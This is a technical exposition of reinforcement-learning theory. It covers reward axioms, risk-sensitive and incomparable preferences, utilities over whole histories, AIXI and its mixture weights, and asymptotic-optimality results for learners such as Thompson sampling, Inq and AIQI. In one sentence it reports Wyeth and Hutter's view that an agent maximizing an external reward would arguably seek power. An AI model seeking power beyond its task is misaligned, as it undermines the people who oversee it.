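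| Reward | Worst cycle | Worst cycle with 0.1 in front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two histories falls from 0.3 to 0, which would require a multiplier of 0, but the gap between the last two falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which would require a multiplier of 1/2. A preference for the best cycle fails for the same reason. If a reward of 0.6 comes first, later rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 become equally good, while a later reward of 1 is still better than both.

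A sum of rewards also can't express a preference for steady rewards, for an even simpler reason. A single cycle with reward 0 is as steady as a single cycle with reward 1. If a reward of 0 is added to the front of each, the first history stays steady but the second does not. No multiplier can turn the zero gap between them into a positive one. Bowling and colleagues discuss the similar goal of taking different actions in two situations, regardless of which action is taken in which.

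Designers can often repair these failures by adding information to the observations. If each observation shows the worst reward so far, the designer can set a new reward equal to the change in that number, and the new rewards add up to the desired utility. To reward steadiness, the designer only needs to show the previous reward. If each observation contains the whole history, every utility can be written as a sum of rewards. The repair therefore works in principle for any preference that satisfies the first four axioms, but each observation may have to contain a great deal of information.

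### Security against bad luck

Extra observations do not help if a preference violates independence. One such preference ranks lotteries by the total reward they guarantee with probability 0.9. It prefers a certain total of 0.5 to a lottery that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, because the lottery guarantees only 0. Now suppose the agent has a 1/2 chance of facing the alternative it chose and otherwise receives 1. Choosing the certain 0.5 still guarantees 0.5, but choosing the lottery now gives 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.8 = 0.9. This guarantees 1, so the agent now prefers the lottery.

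Penalties for variance have the same flaw. In a case that Bowling and colleagues describe, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both first rewards are equally likely and the designer scores a policy by its expected total minus three times the variance.

| Policy for the second reward | Expected total | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
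| Always take 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy gives up a reward of 1 whenever the agent has already been lucky. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their fifth axiom and propose adding information to the state. With that information, this policy can be optimal for some reward, but the preference also violates independence. If a fair coin first decides whether the agent plays the game or receives a total of 3 for certain, always taking 1 then scores 0.19 and taking the opposite scores −1.

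Constraints on averages can cause reversals too. Imagine a taxi that must not use more energy than it gains on average.

| Route | Reward | Energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Route A is allowed on its own and route B is not. But a coin toss between B and C is allowed, and its expected reward is 0.5, twice that of a toss between A and C.

In the usual defence of independence, the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If the result is C, the choice between A and B makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent should choose whichever it prefers. Bowling and colleagues add that even someone who doubts independence will find it hard to accept that the best continuation depends on pasts that never happened. The taxi's constraint creates this dependence, since it permits B only because C might have happened instead. A designer who insists on such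 a constraint must therefore decide whether it applies to the whole plan or to the remaining journey after each event. If it applies again after the toss, the taxi will abandon its plan to take B.

Independence rules out only some risk-sensitive objectives, although Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that it rules out risk sensitivity in general. It excludes guarantees, variance penalties and the preferences in the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate independence. But the expected square root of the total reward, for example, favours certainty and satisfies all four axioms for lotteries.

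### Goals that nobody can compare

Abel and colleagues also question completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass, and a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. A reward function assigns a number to both the walk and the breakfast, so one must rank above the other or the two must be equal.

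Being indifferent between two histories is different from finding them incomparable. If two histories are equal, even a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other, whereas incomparable histories may remain incomparable after such an improvement.

But an agent must send an action in every cycle, and waiting is also an action. If its designer declines to rank happiness and justice, the agent will still end up producing more of one or the other, and chance or a tie-breaking rule will determine which.

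This reply shows that the agent needs only a way to choose, which requires less than a complete ranking. It could follow any policy that no other policy beats. Suppose histories have separate scores for science and art, and one history beats another exactly when it scores at least as high in both and higher in one. History A scores 0.5 for science and 0 for art, history A⁺ scores 0.6 and 0, and history B scores 0 and 0.5. A⁺ beats A, but B is incomparable with both.

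An agent that treats each choice separately could exchange A⁺ for B and later B for A. Neither exchange is clearly a mistake, but together they leave it worse off. An informed agent knows every exchange its environment will offer, so it can avoid this by comparing whole policies at the start and rejecting any that end with A, since keeping A⁺ is better. It must then follow the policy it chose, even when a later exchange looks acceptable on its own.

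Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard many other ways of stating goals as incomplete descriptions of a preference, which a designer can usually complete in several ways. For example, A⁺ ranks above B if science and art count equally, but below B if art counts double. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what the five axioms require and to remain open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical conditions, but they do not ask researchers to give up rewards.

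### Maximizing a utility of the whole history

A designer who accepts the first four axioms but not the fifth can let the agent maximize the expected utility of its entire history. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops this approach for general environments and allows perceptions to contain only observations, without rewards. One of their motives is to let users specify an agent's goals directly. They think that an agent built to maximize an external reward would arguably seek power, whatever rewards its creators chose.

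The optimal policy still follows from alternating maxima and averages:

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · V*(hax).

There is no separate term for the next reward, because V*(h) is now the expected utility of the whole history, including the past. The past can therefore affect choices in new ways. For example, an agent that cares only about its worst cycle, and has once received a reward of 0, has no reason to prefer one action to another from then on.

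In the earlier tree with two cycles, the safe action always gives 0.5, while probing in the first cycle gives 0.1 and has a 0.9 probability of making a reward of 1 available in the second. An agent that judges histories by their worst cycle starts with the safe action, because its lowest reward is then 0.5, compared with 0.1 if it probes first. An agent that judges histories by their best cycle starts with the probe, because its expected highest reward is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 0.5 if it starts with the safe action.

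When an agent lives forever, some utilities have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that one exists if the utility is continuous. A utility is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all continuations of its first n cycles both approach the utility of that history as n grows. Anyone who watches the agent for long enough can then determine its eventual utility as precisely as they like.

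Discounted sums with summable weights pass this test. Long-run averages fail it because no finite stretch of rewards affects them. Ranking sequences by their best cycle also fails, and this can leave an agent with no optimal policy. In the environment where a single press of a button gives a larger reward the later it comes, the best cycle is the one in which the agent presses the button, so no policy is optimal.

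Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. Judging a history by its worst reward is not continuous either, since a long run of ones may or may not be followed by a zero. Yet an optimal policy always exists for this preference if rewards are bounded and the sets of actions and perceptions are finite. As with discounted rewards, the proof starts from a list of ever better policies and a limiting policy that agrees with some of them for as many cycles as we like. Through any cycle n, the limiting policy has the same expected worst reward as the policies that agree with it that far. This is at least as high as their final values, because the worst reward so far can never rise as a history grows. The bound still holds as n increases, so the limiting policy is optimal.

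If the interaction can stop, the designer must also assign utilities to finite histories. Continuity requires the utility of stopping after cycle n to approach the utility of continuing forever as n grows. A designer can therefore make early death very bad, but cannot give an agent a fixed bonus for never dying.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Finite histories need utilities only if the probability missing from a semimeasure means that the interaction stops. Wyeth and Hutter point out that probability can also be missing because a program that predicts the agent's perceptions stops producing predictions, which does not mean that anything in the world has ended.

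On the alternative reading, a semimeasure gives only a lower bound on the probability of each event. Many ordinary probability distributions satisfy all these bounds, and they differ in how they distribute the missing probability. An agent that knows only the bounds is not fully informed, because it cannot tell which of these distributions is the true one.

Suppose an action leads to a win with probability 0.5 and to a loss with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is missing, and no third result is possible. A win has a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0.2. Depending on how we distribute the missing probability, the expected utility is between 0.60 and 0.76. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic agent, which values the action at 0.60.

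They calculate this number with a Choquet integral. For each utility level b, the integral takes the probability that the semimeasure guarantees for a utility of at least b, and it adds up these probabilities over all levels. In the example, a utility of at least 0.2 is certain, because even the worst possible result provides it. For levels between 0.2 and 1, the guaranteed probability is 0.5. The integral is therefore

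0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6.

The same procedure gives the usual expected value for an ordinary probability distribution, and the lowest expected value among all distributions within the limits for a semimeasure of this kind.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Death with utility 0 | 0.56 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.60 |
| Sharing it out in proportion to the known probabilities | 0.70 |
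| Ignorance, assuming the best | 0.76 |

If the agent can get a guaranteed utility of 0.65 by declining the action, it declines under the first two treatments and accepts under the last two, even though the semimeasure and the utilities are the same in all four.

Pessimism has a technical advantage. If a program can approach both the probabilities and a continuous, non-negative utility from below, a program can also approach the pessimistic value from below. This doesn't hold in general when missing probability means death and some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter note that the advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on computing nearly optimal policies. They also concede that reading a semimeasure as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that researchers might instead look for a principled way to distribute the missing probability.

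## The informed agent as a standard for agents that must learn

A designer who cannot build a learning agent from μ can still use μ to judge it. The informed optimum is the highest value any policy can reach in μ, and a learner's shortfall is the informed optimum minus the value of the learner's policy in μ. The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero if the learner does as well as it would have with full knowledge of μ.

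Both values depend on the same discount weights, so the standard depends on how the designer ranks reward sequences. Suppose an environment offers only the reward sequences of Legg's two agents, and a learner receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. The learner's shortfall is zero at a geometric discount rate of 0.99, but about 0.037 at a rate of 0.992, because the 90-cycle search is then worth more than a constant 0.5.

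### AIXI puts a mixture in place of μ

Hutter obtained the learning agent AIXI by changing one symbol in the formula for the informed agent. He replaced μ with ξ, a weighted mixture of all the environments that the agent considers possible. After history h, the mixture predicts the next perception by

ξ(x | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(x | h, a),

where the sum runs over the possible environments ν. The weights w(ν | h) begin as positive numbers chosen by the designer. By Bayes's rule, they then rise for environments that gave a high probability to what the agent has seen and fall for the others. The alternating maxima and averages stay the same, and so do the discount weights, which Legg treats as a free parameter of AIXI. Replacing μ with ξ removes the need to know the environment, but the designer still has to choose an ordering.

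For example, suppose a learner in the two-coins game knows only that the coins are either fair or two-headed, and gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. Its mixture has the same probabilities as the game in which the coins are chosen by lot, so it should guess "two" until the first tail and "one" afterwards. If the coins are two-headed, it has no shortfall. If they are fair, it guesses "two" 4/3 times on average, and each such guess costs it an average of 1/4 of a dollar, so its average shortfall over its whole life is about 33 cents.

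AIXI considers far more environments. In Legg's version, the mixture contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. Each environment starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

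AIXI is by definition the best agent for its mixture, but this is a weak recommendation because the mixture depends on the starting weights. Leike shows how harmful a bad choice of weights can be, starting from any computable deterministic policy, such as "always take the first action". Each environment is given a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The twin receives 99% of the environment's weight. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than that. AIXI never discovers its error, because an environment and its twin look the same to an agent that never deviates.

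Hutter also proved that an agent of this kind is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal if the class includes all computable environments. This is because, whenever two policies differ, some environment gives reward 1 forever after the action that one of them favours and reward 0 forever after any other. By contrast, comparing a learner with the informed agent involves only the environment the learner is in.

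### Heaven and hell

No learner can match the informed agent in every environment. Legg shows this with his version of the two unmarked doors, where one leads to "heaven" and the other to "hell". He then adds a second environment with the doors switched. An agent built for the original environment always walks into hell in the second.

Suppose every cycle gives a reward of 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, and a learner opens the left door with probability q. Its value is q if heaven is on the left and 1 − q if heaven is on the right, while the informed agent's value is 1 in both cases. The learner therefore falls short of the informed agent by 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. These shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, whatever the learner's policy and the discount weights. Legg concludes that the example doesn't reveal a design flaw in AIXI, since no general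 agent can consistently do well in such environments.

### Which history the comparison uses

Researchers have responded with weaker standards that concern only the long run. These standards differ in which histories they use for the comparison.

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the informed optimum in every environment in the class. He uses the term for two different comparisons between the learner and the informed agent. The first is between their average rewards over a lifetime of m cycles, as m grows. Both agents start in the first cycle, and each has its own history. The second is between their future rewards after a given history, as that history grows. The informed agent takes over from the learner, so both start from the same position. The actions in the history can be arbitrary, so the learner may have to continue from a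 position it would never have reached by itself.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare future rewards too, but only after histories that the learner itself produces. Let dₜ be the learner's shortfall at the start of cycle t, measured from its own history. They define two standards:

- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, dₜ tends to 0.
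- A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n tends to 0 as n grows.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

In the door example, an agent that has opened the door to hell has a shortfall of 1 if we compare whole lives. If we instead compare only future rewards, starting from the agent's own history, its shortfall is 0 from the second cycle onward, because the informed agent could not earn anything in hell either. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in these two environments, including one that always picks the wrong door. If a mistake leaves a best possible reward of 0.3 per cycle, an agent that earns 0.3 from then on counts as optimal, even if it could have earned 1 without the mistake.

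Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this weakness and think that any theory of learning without guaranteed recovery probably has to accept it. The alternative is to assume recovery is possible. Leike considers regret, which is how much less total reward an agent receives than an informed agent that has acted from the beginning. In environments with traps, regret may unavoidably grow in proportion to time. But if an asymptotically optimal agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the discount weights meet some minor conditions, its regret grows more slowly than time.

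### Why a shortsighted agent may never learn

Hutter proves that if some policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then the optimal policy for a mixture of that class is self-optimising too. This holds for whole lives because the mixture policy maximizes a weighted average of its values in the different environments, and so minimizes the weighted average of its shortfalls. If another policy's shortfalls all tend to 0, so does their weighted average, and the mixture policy's average can't be larger. Since the true environment has a fixed positive weight, the mixture policy's shortfall there must also tend to 0. The proof for future rewards also requires the weight of the true environment to stay above some positive level as the history grows, which happens with probability 1.

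Whether a self-optimising policy exists depends on both the environments and the discount weights. Hutter shows that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes if the weights have a finite sum and the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ tends to 1, so that the effective horizon grows without bound. Quadratic weights meet these conditions, unlike geometric weights.

A bandit problem shows what goes wrong with geometric weights. In each cycle the agent pulls one of two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Arm B either always gives a reward of 1 or never gives a reward, so a single pull would reveal which. The agent initially assigns probability p to B always giving a reward.

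With geometric weights, never trying B has a value of 1/2. Trying B at once has a value of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · α · 1/2,

since the agent returns to A after one cycle if B pays nothing. The test is worthwhile only if p is greater than (1 − α)/(2 − α). If it is not, the agent pulls A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same decision in the next cycle. The table gives its behaviour when p is 0.05.

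| Weights | Probability p above which a test in cycle k beats never testing | Behaviour when p is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, rate 0.9 | 0.091 | Never tries B |
| Geometric, rate 0.99 | 0.0099 | Tries B in cycle 1 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k + 2) | Tries B in cycle 36 |

(With quadratic weights, cycles 36 and 37 tie as the best time for the test, because an unsuccessful pull costs less later in life.)

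If B always pays, the agent with a rate of 0.9 has a shortfall of 1/2 in every cycle. It has not miscalculated, because by its own weights and beliefs the long-term gain was not worth the likely loss of one reward. A rate of 0.99 only lowers the threshold, and the same thing happens if p is 0.005. With quadratic weights, the agent's horizon eventually becomes long enough to justify the risk for any positive p.

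Yet even at a rate of 0.9, a simple learner that tries B in cycle 1 and then keeps the better arm is strongly asymptotically optimal. Hutter's theorem gives no guarantee for the mixture agent here because self-optimising is a stronger requirement that covers arbitrary histories, including long ones in which nobody has tried B. At the end of such a history, testing B immediately causes a shortfall of 0.05 if B never gives a reward, however late the test comes. Delaying the test reduces this shortfall but increases the one that arises if B always gives a reward, so no policy makes both vanish. With quadratic weights, a test in cycle k causes a shortfall of only 1/(2(k + 1)), which tends to 0.

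### Why a farsighted agent may fail too

One pull is enough to test an arm, but in other environments the test may take much longer. Lattimore and Hutter consider the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their discount weights have a finite sum but never run out. They prove three negative results for deterministic policies:

1. If the discount weights are computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
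2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With quadratic weights, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The result about strong optimality can be illustrated with an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, because each one would lower its value. Suppose the geometric rate is 0.99 and, after some cycle T, the agent never chooses "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical until the agent makes such a run after cycle T. From the 29th "down" onward, each "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at most 1/2, while the informed agent can get about 0.75 by starting the run at once. The same construction works for any computable weights if the run covers about a quarter of the remaining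 weight.

The result about computable policies has a simpler proof. If a program can compute the agent's next action, another program can run an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent always receives 0, while the informed agent always receives 1.

With quadratic weights, the problem is the length of the test. An agent in cycle t has an effective horizon of t cycles, so a reward can matter to it even if the agent must first choose "down" from cycle t to cycle 2t. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4 until such a run unlocks a reward of 1. If there is nothing to unlock, an agent that makes these runs infinitely often keeps lowering its average value, because each run takes up half of its life so far. An agent that stops making them has a shortfall of at least 1/8 if the reward exists. The growing horizon helped with the bandit, but it is a disadvantage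 here because the tests needed to find a reward can grow with it.

Geometric weights avoid this problem because their horizon is constant. For these weights, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. With probability 1/n, it also begins a burst of random actions in cycle n that lasts about log n cycles. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up about a hundred of the first million cycles.

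The agent changes its model only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list and always fits. The final model might still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried. But if acting on it kept causing substantial losses, infinitely many bursts would begin at times when better behaviour within the agent's horizon would expose the error. With two actions, random choices match the right h actions with probability 2⁻ʰ, so one burst would eventually expose it.

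This agent also shows how weak the standard is when mistakes are irreversible. If a lethal button stays within reach, the agent eventually presses it with probability 1, because it never stops trying random actions, and it then has no shortfall on its own history.

Lattimore and Hutter expect the positive result to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the agent's age, and the negative result for quadratic weights to extend to horizons that grow at least in proportion to age. They leave the cases in between open. They also note that the positive result no longer holds if the designer replaces discount weights with plain sums in reward-summable environments.

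AIXI fails the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter believe occasional bursts of exploration would fix this.

### Learners that never stop exploring

Later work extended the positive results to environments that involve chance. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It therefore still occasionally acts as if an unlikely environment were the true one. Leike proves that such an agent's value converges to the informed optimum and that, in environments that allow recovery, its regret grows more slowly than time.

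Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe Thompson sampling as weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. Its value, averaged over all possible histories, can still converge to the optimal value. For example, suppose an agent's shortfall in each cycle n is independently 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Its expected shortfall tends to 0, but because the sum of 1/n is infinite, the shortfall almost surely returns to 1 infinitely often.

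Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, meets the strong standard with probability 1 in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The discount weights must give it a bounded horizon, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a number of cycles m such that, whatever the agent's age, at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies more than m cycles ahead. Geometric weights satisfy this condition, but quadratic weights do not.

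Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. Given its starting weights, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring tends to 0. But it has a positive chance of completing any expedition from which it still expects to learn. Inq escapes the earlier impossibility result because it explores at random. It can make long runs of "down" ever rarer without ruling them out, whereas a deterministic agent must eventually give them up for good.

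Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in this class, because its horizon may grow faster than it learns about distant consequences. They also stress that meeting the standard does not make an agent useful, since an agent that kills itself in the first cycle and receives rewards of 0 afterwards meets it. Inq is not computable, and no computable agent could have the same guarantee. They tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards. It performed about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 by 10 grid and better on a 20 by 20 grid.

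AIXI, Thompson sampling and Inq all use explicit models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents an agent, AIQI, that instead predicts its own future discounted reward for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but acts at random with a small, fixed probability, so it cannot be expected to reach the optimum exactly. The paper's theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall on its own history eventually stays below or arbitrarily close to a chosen tolerance ε. At a geometric discount rate of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows random actions in at most one cycle in 10,000 and requires predictions that cover at least 917 cycles.

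The proof assumes that AIQI's candidate predictors include the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct predictions depend on how AIQI itself will act. One way to satisfy it is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The result extends from geometric weights to weights that decrease faster, but those do not make the agent more farsighted.

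AIQI is not self-optimising, even in some classes of environments where a self-optimising policy exists and AIXI would therefore be self-optimising. The difference appears when someone else has chosen the past actions. Suppose an operator has always taken the first step towards a large reward and then turned back. AIQI learns that the first step brings little reward, because it predicts what follows if the behaviour it has seen continues. An agent that models the environment can work out what would happen if it kept going.
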